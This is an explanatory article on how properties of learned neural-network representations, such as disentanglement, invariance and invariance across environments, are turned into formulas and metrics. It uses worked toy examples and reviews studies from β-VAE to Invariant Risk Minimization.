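# Measuring the properties of a good representation: a concept and the formulas that stand for it

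## What a property of a representation is, and how it becomes a formula

When a neural network sorts photographs into categories, its early layers turn each photograph's pixels into a list of numbers, and its later layers compute a label from that list. The list is the network's *representation* of the photograph, the function that produces it is the *encoder*, and each number in it is a *code*. An encoder may turn a grey 64-by-64 image, which has 4,096 pixel values, into as few as ten codes. *Factors* are quantities, such as an object's position, its colour or the lighting, that vary from picture to picture and partly determine what each picture looks like. A factor that is irrelevant to the task is a *nuisance*.

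Two representations can hold the same information but differ in what is easy to do with them. Grosse (2013), in *What is representation learning?*, borrows the vision scientist David Marr's example of Arabic and Roman numerals. Both name the same numbers, but only Arabic numerals allow simple addition column by column. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) start their review of the field, *Representation Learning*, by observing that the performance of machine learning methods depends heavily on the representation they use, and that engineers were spending much of their effort designing representations by hand. Representation learning is the attempt to get good representations from data instead.

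### Why accurate predictions are not enough

A network can be accurate even if its representation lacks the properties its designers wanted. Write the network as f = c∘h, where h is the encoder and c, the *head*, maps the representation to a prediction. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) takes any network of this form, appends another quantity to the representation (say, the brightness of the room) and extends the head so that it ignores the addition. The predictions don't change, but a representation that had no lighting information now contains it. So accuracy can't show that a representation is free of a nuisance, compact, or invariant. In general, predictions determine whether a representation has a property only if the property holds for all the permitted encoder-and-head pairs that make those predictions, or for none of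 them.

The same construction limits what researchers can conclude from a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a factor from a representation. For instance, a linear probe might predict brightness from the codes. On the extended representation, this probe predicts brightness perfectly, although the network does not use brightness.

Trained networks that perform similarly can have representations with different properties. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of image and speech models. Models that did about equally well on later tasks differed substantially in how stable their representations were under changes to the input and in how well they kept factors apart. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker difference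 between two small networks that output the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other by ordinary gradient descent. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the researchers could draw the behaviour of every hidden neuron as an image. The evolved network was close to modular, while the trained one split single concepts into pieces and tangled the pieces together. The researchers hypothesise that large models share this disorder and generalise worse because of it, but the skull example cannot establish this.

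Bengio and colleagues distinguish two goals for a representation. An *invariant* representation is insensitive to some factor and so discards it, while a *disentangled* one keeps the factors but separates them. They lean towards disentangling because the same representation may have to serve several tasks, and it is hard to know in advance which factors those tasks will need. A classifier can be trained to make fewer mistakes, but disentangling has no such obvious target. They ask "how do we translate that into appropriate training criteria?" and call the question clearly open.

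### A dot on a square, encoded twice

The difficulty appears even with only two factors. Suppose every image shows a white dot on a black square, and the factors are the dot's horizontal position x and vertical position y. An *aligned* encoder outputs (x, y). A *rotated* encoder outputs ((x+y)/√2, (x−y)/√2), which is the same position measured on axes turned by 45 degrees, with one sign flipped. Both encoders are constructed by hand, so we know exactly what each one does.

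Distances between dots are the same in both sets of codes. Dots at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5) are 0.5 apart in the aligned codes. In the rotated codes they differ by 0.7/√2 and −0.1/√2, and the square root of 0.245 + 0.005 is again 0.5. Linear predictions also agree, since any weighted sum of the aligned codes is also a weighted sum of the rotated ones. For example, x is the sum of the two rotated codes divided by √2, so a linear probe recovers it without error from either encoder. But moving the dot 0.1 to the right changes only one aligned code, whereas it changes both rotated codes by about 0.07 each. Only the aligned encoder gives each factor its own code, so the rotated one is called *entangled*.

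Whether the two encoders are equally good depends on the learning algorithm that uses their codes. Grosse sorts learning algorithms by the operation that has to be meaningful. Nearest-neighbour methods need distances and linear classifiers need dot products, and the encoders are interchangeable for both. Decision trees split on one axis at a time. A tree trained on the aligned codes needs only one split to determine whether the dot is in the left half of the square. On the rotated codes that boundary is diagonal, so the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of splits.

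People who agree that they want disentangling may still disagree about whether a rotated code for the dot's position is disentangled. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) trained variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a few noisy codes and then rebuild it, on pictures of circles in varying positions. Some of the models learned position almost perfectly, but along rotated axes. The researchers accept a rotation within position but count one that mixes position with colour as a fault. They also point out that the right axes are often unclear. Colour, for example, can be described by red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness. If the dots moved along diagonal rails, the "rotated" encoder would be the one with a separate code for each factor.

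A single further tool brings out the difference in numbers. The *mutual information* between two quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(U;V) = E[ log ( p(u,v) / (p(u)p(v)) ) ]

The mutual information between two variables is zero when they are independent. If the dot is equally likely to be at any of the square's four corners, x and y are independent and contain 1 bit each. One aligned code carries 1 bit about x and 0 about y. The rotated code built from x+y reveals x when the sum is 0 or 2, which happens half the time, and gives no information about x when the sum is 1. It therefore carries half a bit about x and, by symmetry, half a bit about y. The same is true of the code built from x−y. But each encoder's pair of codes carries the full 2 bits. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) centre their argument in *On Mutual Information Maximization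 for Representation Learning* on the general fact that mutual information does not change under any smooth, invertible recoding. Computed on the whole representation, it is therefore the same for the aligned and rotated encoders.

### From words to a number

Turning a property stated in words into a score usually takes three steps. Researchers write a *formal definition*, an exact condition meant to express the property. They relax it into a *metric*, a graded quantity that they can compute for a real network. Then they calculate an *estimate* of the metric from a finite sample. Each step can lose the property, which may lead to a *false positive*, a high score for a representation that lacks the property, or a *false negative*, a low score for one that has it. Construct validity is the extent to which the final score still measures the property as stated in words.

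Plachouras and colleagues quote a formal definition of the property "each factor has its own code". It requires that each code share no information with the other codes, and that each code and its factor determine each other completely, or I(code; factor) = H(code, factor), where I is the information the pair shares and H is the pair's uncertainty, both in bits. On the four corners, the aligned encoder meets the definition, with both sides of the equation equal to 1 bit, but the rotated encoder fails because I is half a bit and H is 2 bits.

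So far the definition matches the verbal description. Now suppose the dots tend to lie near the diagonal of the square, so that x and y are correlated. The aligned encoder still gives each factor its own code, but the two codes now carry information about each other, so the encoder fails the first condition. This is a false negative caused by the correlation in the data. A definition can also be too weak. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) defines modularity, roughly, as no code mixing factors. Under that definition, an encoder that maps every image to the same value is perfectly modular, even though its output carries no information about the image. The paper therefore scores informativeness separately.

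The meaning shifts most easily when the exact condition is relaxed. A trained network almost never satisfies that condition, so a weaker one has to replace it. Plachouras and colleagues, who note that the strict definition often suits only toy datasets, train a probe to predict one factor, change a different factor in the input, and measure how much the probe's error grows. In the rotated dot example, moving the dot upwards raises one code and lowers the other by the same amount. The probe predicts x from the sum of the two codes, which stays fixed, so its error does not grow and the rotated encoder gets a perfect score.

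Watters and colleagues used another relaxation, which measures the gap between the most informative code and the second most informative code for each factor. On the four corners, the aligned encoder scores 1 and the rotated one scores 0, since its codes tie at half a bit. In their trained models, this metric gave a cleanly rotated map of the square a score near zero and a badly tangled map a higher score. Two metrics for disentangling thus give opposite results on the same encoder because they measure different properties. The gap measures whether a factor has a code of its own, while the other metric measures whether a factor can be read without interference from the others. For many purposes the second property seems more sensible to aim for, but it is not what the formal definition required.

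A seemingly technical difference between a definition and its formula can matter. Plachouras and colleagues define invariance by the distance between an input's representations before and after a change, but measure it by cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores lengths. An aligned encoder's codes for dots at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are 0.85 apart, yet their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum.

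The last step, from metric to estimate, is hardest for mutual information. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) considered any procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence for every distribution. They proved that, for N of at least 50, such a bound will almost always be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a million samples that is roughly 47 bits, however large the true value. This is because a sample can easily miss events rarer than one in N, and a guaranteed bound has to hold whatever those events contribute. Estimates without such a guarantee can still be accurate. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits for pairs of distorted digit images that share only the digit, and whose true mutual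 information is therefore about 3.3 bits. In another test of the same kind, with networks trained from scratch, the estimates were still rising with sample size at around 100,000 samples. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested three classes of estimator and found that each can beat the others under particular conditions, so none is a safe default.

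An estimate can also change while the quantity it stands for stays the same. If x varies continuously, the aligned code for x carries infinitely many bits about the dot's position, one for every binary digit. Sorting the code into 16 equal bins gives an estimate of 4 bits (for evenly spread dots), and using 256 bins gives 8. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) found that this problem affected the evidence for a well-known claim that networks gradually compress information about their inputs during training. In the networks concerned, which add no noise and use smooth, strictly increasing activation functions, the true mutual information between input and representation is either infinite or constant, so it cannot fall. The binned estimate fell because the representations of inputs from the same class clustered together and landed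 in the same bins. The earlier experiments had detected this clustering, which researchers interpreted as compression.

### Measuring with a formula and training on it

A metric describes a representation that already exists. The same formula becomes an *objective* when training adjusts the encoder to raise or lower its value, and a formula can work well in one role and badly in the other. Suppose the metric for "unaffected by lighting" is the distance between the codes of a bright and a dim picture of the same dot. This is a reasonable measurement of a fixed encoder, but when it is used as an objective, training can drive it towards zero by shrinking every code, including the part that records the dot's position.

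Tschannen and colleagues tested mutual information in this second role. They cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, trained encoders to maximise the estimated mutual information between the representations of the two halves, and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the top half's representation. When the encoders were invertible by design, the true mutual information was at its maximum whatever the weights. Training still improved the classifier's accuracy, so the improvement must have come from quirks of the estimator and the architecture. They also trained an invertible encoder to make the classifier fail, and its accuracy fell below the roughly 85% that raw pixels give, although the mutual information was still at its maximum. Similarly, a PNG file keeps all the information in an image, but few people would want to run a linear classifier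 on the compressed bits. More flexible estimators came closer to the true mutual information than simple ones but yielded worse representations.

Sometimes the objective and the metric are computed on different numbers. The encoder of a VAE outputs a mean and a spread for each code. Training uses random samples drawn from these, but users generally take the means as the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 such models with objectives meant to make the codes independent. As they gave independence more weight in the objective, the dependence among the sampled codes generally fell, but the dependence among the means generally rose, except under one method, whose objective acts on the means directly.

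Locatello and colleagues also gave a partial but discouraging answer to the question of training criteria. If x and y are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the rotated pair has exactly the same distribution as the aligned pair, so a criterion that depends only on the images cannot favor either. They proved that the same problem arises for any independent factors, because there is always an invertible recoding that mixes all of them and leaves the distribution unchanged. Choosing between the representations therefore requires something else, such as labels or a bias built into the model.

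Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, propose one such preference. They trained two models on images of a blurred dot. A standard VAE spread the dot's position over four codes, while a β-VAE, which is penalised more heavily for each bit it stores, used two. They suggest that codes line up with factors when the factors contribute unequally to rebuilding the image, because the model then gains by giving each factor a different amount of capacity. In their experiments horizontal and vertical position received equal capacity, so this account does not predict a preference for (x, y) over the rotated pair.

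## Invariance to transformations: distances, firing rates and information

A representation is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input leaves the representation unchanged. If an encoder should record only which animal is in a photograph, rotating the photograph, shifting it sideways or relighting the scene should not alter its codes. Let f be the encoder (in this section without the head), x an input and T a transformation. The exact definition is f(Tx) = f(x) for every input x and every T in a chosen set, such as all rotations. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) treats invariance as a special case of *equivariance*, where transforming the input changes the output in a corresponding way. For example, rotating a picture should rotate the box that a detector draws around a ship but leave the label "ship" unchanged.

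An encoder can be invariant to one transformation and sensitive to others. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes image networks that average each feature over all positions in the picture. This made them much more robust to shifts, but not significantly more robust to rotation or rescaling.

### Distances between codes

Trained encoders rarely satisfy the definition exactly, so researchers measure how far the codes move:

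‖f(x) − f(Tx)‖

They average this distance over inputs and transformations, and zero is a perfect score. Multiplying every code by 0.1 cuts the distance tenfold, although the head could undo the change by multiplying its weights by ten. This is a flaw in the metric, because the shrunken codes are no closer to satisfying the exact definition. An encoder that maps every picture to the same codes gets a perfect score and does satisfy the definition, but people want an encoder that ignores the lighting and still records the animal, and the definition doesn't require the second part.

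Kvinge and colleagues measure the distance from the average over all transformed versions of an input, rather than from the original, and divide it by the average distance between the codes of different inputs. The division cancels any rescaling, and a constant encoder now gives an undefined result, 0/0. If relighting moves a picture's codes by 0.2 and two random pictures are typically 2.0 apart, the ratio is 0.1. If we then add one code that relighting never changes but that differs by 10 between random pictures, relighting still moves the codes by 0.2, but random pictures are now √(2² + 10²) ≈ 10.2 apart, and the ratio falls to about 0.02.

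The old codes are exactly as sensitive to lighting as they were. Whether the lower ratio is misleading depends on the next step in the computation. A nearest-neighbour search over all the codes is less sensitive to lighting, because the new code dominates the distances. But a linear classifier can put all its weight on the old codes, in which case it is as sensitive to lighting as before.

Kvinge and colleagues applied their metrics to networks that classify handwritten digits and overhead images of ships, using rotations in steps of 45 degrees. Networks with random weights could score as more invariant than networks that had learned rotation invariance or had it built in. Starting from pretrained weights made a network more invariant when measured with some distances but not others. Kvinge and colleagues also warn that a network may look invariant on images unlike its training data because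 it responds weakly to all of them.

Such scores are easier to interpret when compared with a random baseline. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) studies transformers trained on three-dimensional objects and divides the change in the inner products between their internal vectors by the value for a random baseline. The transformers' attention maps, the weights they use to combine parts of the input, became more invariant to rotation as training included more rotated copies.

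Another common choice is the cosine similarity between f(x) and f(Tx). Rescaling the codes does not affect it, but a constant encoder gets the maximum of 1.

### Firing rates and predictions

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed a score for single units that also requires the unit to be selective. They set a threshold for each unit so that it "fires", or exceeds the threshold, for 1% of random inputs. Then they find the inputs that drive the unit hardest, transform them slightly, and record how often it still fires. The score is

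S = L / G

where L is the firing rate on the transformed inputs and G the rate on random ones. With G at 0.01, the highest possible score is 100. A unit that always fires has L = G = 1 and scores only 1, so a constant encoder no longer looks good. Rescaling has no effect either, because the threshold moves with the codes.

The tests used synthetic stripes and natural video. For video, the transformed inputs were the frames just before and after the one that activated the unit. In a convolutional network, the invariance score for sideways movement in video rose from 15.2 in the first layer to 23.0 in the second, and the score for objects turning in depth rose from 10.7 to 19.3. Depth helped only modestly in stacked autoencoders, which have no invariance built in. Deeper networks gained some invariance to rotation but became slightly less invariant to translation.

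The network's score averages only its best units, which in the depth experiments were the top 20%. Goodfellow and colleagues did this so that a network wouldn't score lower for using one group of units for an object's identity and another for its orientation. But it means that the other 80% of units can vary with the lighting without lowering the score. The score also misses changes in a unit's response that stay above the threshold, because the unit still counts as firing. The score therefore measures whether some units reliably detect a feature under the transformation, which is a weaker condition than f(Tx) = f(x).

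The most lenient test compares only the final predictions for x and Tx. Kvinge and colleagues apply it to a classifier's output probabilities. An invariant encoder always gives invariant predictions, but they prove that predictions can also be invariant when the encoder is not. This happens in the earlier network, whose head ignores an added brightness code. The added code does no harm in the original task but can cause problems if someone reuses the representation for another task.

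### Carrying no information is different from not changing

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define invariance using mutual information instead of distances. A representation z is invariant to a nuisance n if their mutual information, I(z;n), is zero. This definition also covers encoders that add noise and nuisances that are not simple transformations, such as an object blocking the view. They state that for a deterministic encoder and a group of transformations such as rotations, invariance holds if and only if f(Tx) = f(x). A counterexample with two coin flips shows that this equivalence does not always hold.

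Let b and n be independent fair bits, where b records whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and n whether a lamp is on. The encoder outputs z = b XOR n, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. z equals b when the lamp is off and the opposite of b when it is on, so z is 1 half the time in both cases, and I(z;n) = 0. But switching the lamp flips z in every picture. The encoder is therefore perfectly invariant to the lamp if invariance means zero mutual information, but as sensitive as possible if it means that z stays the same when the lamp is switched.

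Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, make a general point that explains the discrepancy. Invariance concerns what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and observations alone cannot determine the effect of an intervention. A list of z and n for a million pictures would look the same if the encoder ignored the lamp and tossed a coin instead.

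The definitions can also disagree the other way round. Suppose the lamp is on for 90% of the cats and off for 90% of the dogs, and the encoder outputs b. Switching the lamp never changes the code, but the code carries about 0.53 bits of information about the lamp. (Achille and Soatto would not call the lamp a nuisance if b were the label, because they require a nuisance to be independent of the label. By the same rule, the lamp does count as a nuisance for the task of predicting b XOR n, which nobody could do without it.)

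Mutual information can also stop being zero when codes are combined. If the XOR encoder is given a second code equal to b, neither code alone carries any information about the lamp, but together they determine it exactly, so the mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Adding a code that the transformation never changes improved the distance ratio in the earlier example, but here it makes the representation no longer invariant by the information measure.

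In *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, Achille and Soatto (2017) explicitly ask for invariants that are "uninformative, not constant". This condition suits someone who wants to keep an attribute from leaking out of the codes, as discussed in a later section, but it is wrong for someone who wants the same picture treated the same way under any lighting.

The information definition does have an attractive consequence. If the codes keep everything the input x reveals about the label y, then

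I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

for any nuisance n that affects the codes only through the input. Suppose the label takes 1 bit and the codes hold 5 bits about the picture. At most 4 of those bits can concern a nuisance, and an encoder that holds only 1 bit has no room for any. Training can therefore aim for invariance by compressing, without a list of nuisances. But for a network with continuous codes and no noise, I(z;x) is often infinite, as the previous section explained, and then the bound is empty. Achille and Soatto's approach relies on noise to limit the information.

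### Training for invariance without collapse

Self-supervised learning, which trains encoders without labels, often uses invariance as an objective. A program makes two altered versions of each image, typically by cropping it and distorting its colours, and training makes their codes more similar. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (2023) points out that the invariance objective alone can produce a constant representation, which is invariant to the input as well as to the alterations. This outcome, called *collapse*, reduces the loss to exactly zero, so nothing in the objective discourages it.

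Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, separate the objective into two parts. They scale every image's codes to length 1, which rules out shrinking but still allows collapse to a single point. Their *alignment* loss is the average distance between two versions of the same image, raised to a chosen power. Their *uniformity* loss is

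log E[ exp( −t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ) ]

where x and y are independently drawn images and t is a positive constant. Lower values are better for both losses. If the encoder is constant, every distance is zero and the uniformity loss is log 1 = 0, the worst possible value. Take two codes per image, so that the images lie on a circle, and t = 2. An encoder that sends half the images to one point and half to the opposite point gets −0.69, while one that spreads them evenly gets about −1.58. A penalty on the average dot product could not separate these two encoders, since in both cases the average is zero.

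Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on small photographs, and the most accurate ones had low values of both the alignment and uniformity losses. When they weighted alignment much more heavily than uniformity, the encoder mapped every image to the same point. They also took a poorly tuned encoder and trained it further on one loss at a time. That loss improved, but the other loss and the accuracy got worse. Training on both raised accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the correlation that reducing both losses improves accuracy. The two losses are not always the best objective, though. In classifying movie-review sentiment, the best encoder trained on them alone reached 73.8% accuracy, against 77.5% for the standard contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

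Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, prevent collapse with a term for each code separately. The codes have no fixed length, and the invariance term is the mean squared distance between the two versions. The variance term is, apart from a tiny constant,

max(0, 1 − standard deviation of the code)

averaged over the codes. A constant code incurs a penalty of about 1, and shrinking a code's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 costs 0.9, so neither trick is free any more. However, an encoder could still satisfy this term by making every code a copy of the same one. A third term therefore penalises the covariance between codes. Bardes and colleagues tested the results with a linear classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without the variance term training collapsed, with it accuracy was 57.5%, and with the covariance term as well it was 68.6%. *Radial-VCReg* (2026)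 still builds on these three terms. Other methods avoid collapse without a variance term, by treating the two versions of the image asymmetrically during training.

The final representation may not be invariant even when this objective is low, because VICReg computes its loss on the output of an extra network, the *expander*, which users discard after training. According to Bardes and colleagues, the expander partly serves to eliminate information that differs between the two versions' representations. The representation that people keep may therefore still contain that information.

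### Which invariances trained networks have

The distance metrics test only the transformations that a researcher thinks of. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for invariances without choosing transformations in advance. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until the activations at one stage of a network matched those for a natural image. They call the result a *model metamer*. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the natural image and the activations matched far more closely than for random pairs of images. If people share the network's invariances, they should recognise the metamer too.

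About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard visual networks, recognition fell as the matched stage got later, nearing chance (about 6%) at the last stages. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave the same pattern, as did networks trained without labels. The networks have invariances that people lack, which tests on rotations or shifts would not have revealed. The method also detects a constant encoder, for which any image is a metamer of any other.

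Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, made the metamers easier to recognise, although those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random alterations of the same size did not help. Robustness itself does not seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness to such attacks was only weakly correlated with how recognisable the metamers were (0.31, not statistically significant).

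Recognition of a metamer by other networks was a good predictor of recognition by people, so many of the excess invariances are probably peculiar to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Late-layer metamers of a single network were still unrecognisable, but metamers matched to several convolutional networks at once could look natural. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs.

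Nanda and colleagues measured how far two networks share their invariances. They generated images that the first network represents almost identically to the originals, then used CKA, a similarity index with a maximum of 1, to compare the second network's representations of the generated and original images. For two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the usual comparison of their representations of ordinary images gave a CKA of 0.967, but the shared-invariance score was only 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. For two adversarially trained networks, it was about 0.93 in both directions. When they searched for images on which the second network would differ as much as possible, every pair of networks scored below 0.1, so networks that agree on average over generated images can still disagree almost totally in the worst case.

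Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, compared a representation metric with model behaviour. They rotated written characters and measured cosine similarity in four image encoders. Similarity generally fell as the angle grew, most steeply for DINOv2 and less for SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They then showed full models two images and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. Despite its encoder's relatively stable codes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes for only 2% of the truly rotated pairs of printed letters. It rejected all the mismatched pairs, so its accuracy was 51%, about chance. Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised 79% of the rotated letters and GPT-5.2 recognised 53%, although GPT-5.2 reached 99% on photographs, which were tested with a different set of angles.

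This does not show that the encoders lack invariance. The question is about the rotation itself, and would be harder to answer if the encoder discarded orientation. High cosine similarity between a letter and its rotated copy is also hard to interpret without knowing the similarity between different letters, which could be just as high.

### A unified framework, tested on small examples

Plachouras and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers routinely evaluate representations for informativeness, equivariance, invariance and disentanglement, and also for performance on later tasks. They define invariance by the raw distance but measure it by cosine similarity. The table applies both formulas to encoders whose behaviour is known. With the first encoder, relighting a picture changes its code from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

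| Encoder | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Relighting changes (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| Same codes, multiplied by 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Same codes, with 10 added to each | 1.41 | 0.995 |
| Same codes, plus a third code that stays at 10 | 1.41 | 0.990 |
| Constant encoder, always (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| XOR code, written as −1 or 1 | 2 | −1 |

Both formulas give the constant encoder a perfect score, and both detect the flips of the XOR code. Cosine similarity fixes the problem with rescaling but has a worse problem with adding a constant. Adding 10 to each code raises the similarity from 0 to 0.995, although relighting still moves the codes just as far and a linear probe can read the lighting just as easily.

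Plachouras and colleagues found that contrastive image models were more invariant to JPEG compression than models trained with supervision or trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Larger ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, were less invariant than smaller ones. A standard ResNet's final codes are averages of non-negative values, so the cosine similarity of any two images is at least 0, whereas a transformer's codes can have either sign, so their similarity can be negative. Comparisons within one family are therefore safer than comparisons across families, and reporting the similarity between unrelated images would help with both.

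The framework's other measurements could catch some of these errors. A constant encoder would fail the informativeness test, in which a probe predicts factors from the codes. Another probe uses the codes from before and after a transformation to predict how strong the transformation was. It would succeed on the encoder with 10 added, showing that the codes still respond to the lighting. Plachouras and colleagues ran this second probe for changes such as hue and brightness in images and pitch in speech. They measured invariance only for JPEG compression and for reverberation in speech, and did not run the probe on either.

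## Invariance across environments: a training penalty that misses its own definition

The formulas for invariance to transformations measure whether the codes change when the input does. A representation can also be invariant in the sense that its relation to the label stays the same across data sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces this idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network can classify nearly all the training pictures by the colour of the background. A network that does this then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

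Ordinary training pools all the pictures and minimises the average error, which rewards the shortcut. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other. Comparing the two shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable, whereas a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. Arjovsky and colleagues call each such source of data an *environment*. Their proposal, Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), is to keep only the features for which the same predictor is the best possible in every environment. This requires knowing which environment each picture came from, information that the usual shuffling of the data discards.

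### The definition

Write the network as f = c∘h again, with encoder h and head c, and let R_e(f) be its *risk*, or average loss, in environment e. The encoder is invariant across a set of environments if there is a single head c such that

R_e(c∘h) ≤ R_e(c′∘h) for every other head c′ and every environment e

For squared error, the best head outputs the average label for each value of the representation, and for cross-entropy it outputs a fixed function of that average. The definition is therefore equivalent to

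E_e[Y | h(X) = z] = E_e′[Y | h(X) = z]

for any two environments e and e′ and every value z that occurs in both. In other words, a given set of codes must mean the same thing for the label wherever it turns up.

The codes themselves can have different distributions in different environments. In one of Arjovsky and colleagues' examples, X₁ causes Y, which causes X₂, and the variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both environments, while the best coefficient for predicting it from X₂ is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. X₁ is therefore the invariant feature, but a method that required codes to have the same distribution in every environment would reject it.

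A constant encoder satisfies the definition whenever the average label is the same in all environments. IRM therefore minimizes total risk over the encoder and head pairs that satisfy the definition.

### From the definition to a penalty

This search is hard to carry out because checking the condition for one encoder requires finding the best head in every environment, and training changes the encoder thousands of times. Arjovsky and colleagues made three simplifications to get a version they could compute, IRMv1.

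They first considered only linear heads, reasoning that a flexible encoder could do any nonlinear computation itself. The best linear head for squared error has an explicit formula, so checking a head needs no search.

They then fixed the head to the number 1. The encoder can absorb any linear head, so the model can still make all the same predictions. Fixing the head also prevents a rescaling problem that affects raw distances between codes too. With a free head, training could push their intended penalty towards zero just by shrinking the codes and enlarging the head to match. Once the head is 1, the encoder's output is the prediction f, and the condition is that multiplying every prediction by the same constant would not lower the risk in any environment.

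Finally, they softened the condition into a penalty that gradient descent can lower bit by bit. IRMv1 minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ ( d/dw R_e(w·f) at w = 1 )² ]

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A more obvious penalty would have been the squared distance between the head and each environment's best head. When they tried this on the example with X₁ and X₂, it jumped at exactly the encoder they wanted, because the best head's weight on X₂ grows without limit as the encoder scales X₂ down towards zero. The derivative changes smoothly.

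With squared error (halved, as is conventional), the derivative equals E_e[f²] − E_e[fY], so the penalty is zero when

E_e[f²] = E_e[fY]

in every environment. Every predictor that meets the original definition also meets this condition, but the converse need not hold. Arjovsky and colleagues knew this. They noted that a predictor that always outputs 0 incurs no penalty, even where the average label is not 0. They expected the error term to weed out such cases, and left open whether a non-invariant predictor could survive both terms.

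### Two bits

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that one can, in a problem with only two input bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit X₁ stands for the animal's shape and differs from Y with probability α. The bit X₂ stands for the background colour and differs from Y with probability β. An environment is a pair (α, β). Since α is the same in all environments and β varies, an invariant predictor should use shape and ignore colour.

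In the training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), colour is the more reliable bit. Ordinary training gives a predictor that outputs 0.89 when both bits are +1 but −0.31 when shape is +1 and colour is −1, so its sign follows the colour. IRM gives 0.5·X₁, because the average label is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 when the shape bit is +1. The relaxed condition leads to the same predictor. In the test environment (0.25, 0.9), where the correlation between colour and label reverses, the ordinary predictor gets the sign wrong 90% of the time and its loss is 0.985. IRM's loss is 0.375, the same as in training. Always answering 0 would give a loss of 0.5.

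In the next example, the training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), where shape is the more reliable bit, and the test environment is (0.1, 0.9). The table gives the outputs when shape is +1. Flipping both bits flips the sign of the output.

| Predictor | Output, colour +1 | Output, colour −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.9375 | 0.4464 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.30 |
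| Relaxed IRM | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The relaxed version relies on colour more than ordinary training does, although it was meant to remove colour. Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ordinary training, but the outputs they list for it give 0.30. The ranking is the same with either figure.

We can check by hand that it incurs no penalty. In the environment (0.1, 0.2), both bits are right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. They therefore agree 74% of the time, when the output is ±0.9557, and disagree 26% of the time, when it is ±0.2943. This gives

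E[f²] = 0.74 × 0.9557² + 0.26 × 0.2943² ≈ 0.698

For E[fY], we subtract the cases where the output has the wrong sign. Shape alone is right with probability 0.18, and colour alone with probability 0.08, so

E[fY] = (0.72 − 0.02) × 0.9557 + (0.18 − 0.08) × 0.2943 ≈ 0.698

In the environment (0.1, 0.25), the same steps give

E[f²] = 0.70 × 0.9557² + 0.30 × 0.2943² ≈ 0.665

E[fY] = 0.65 × 0.9557 + 0.15 × 0.2943 ≈ 0.665

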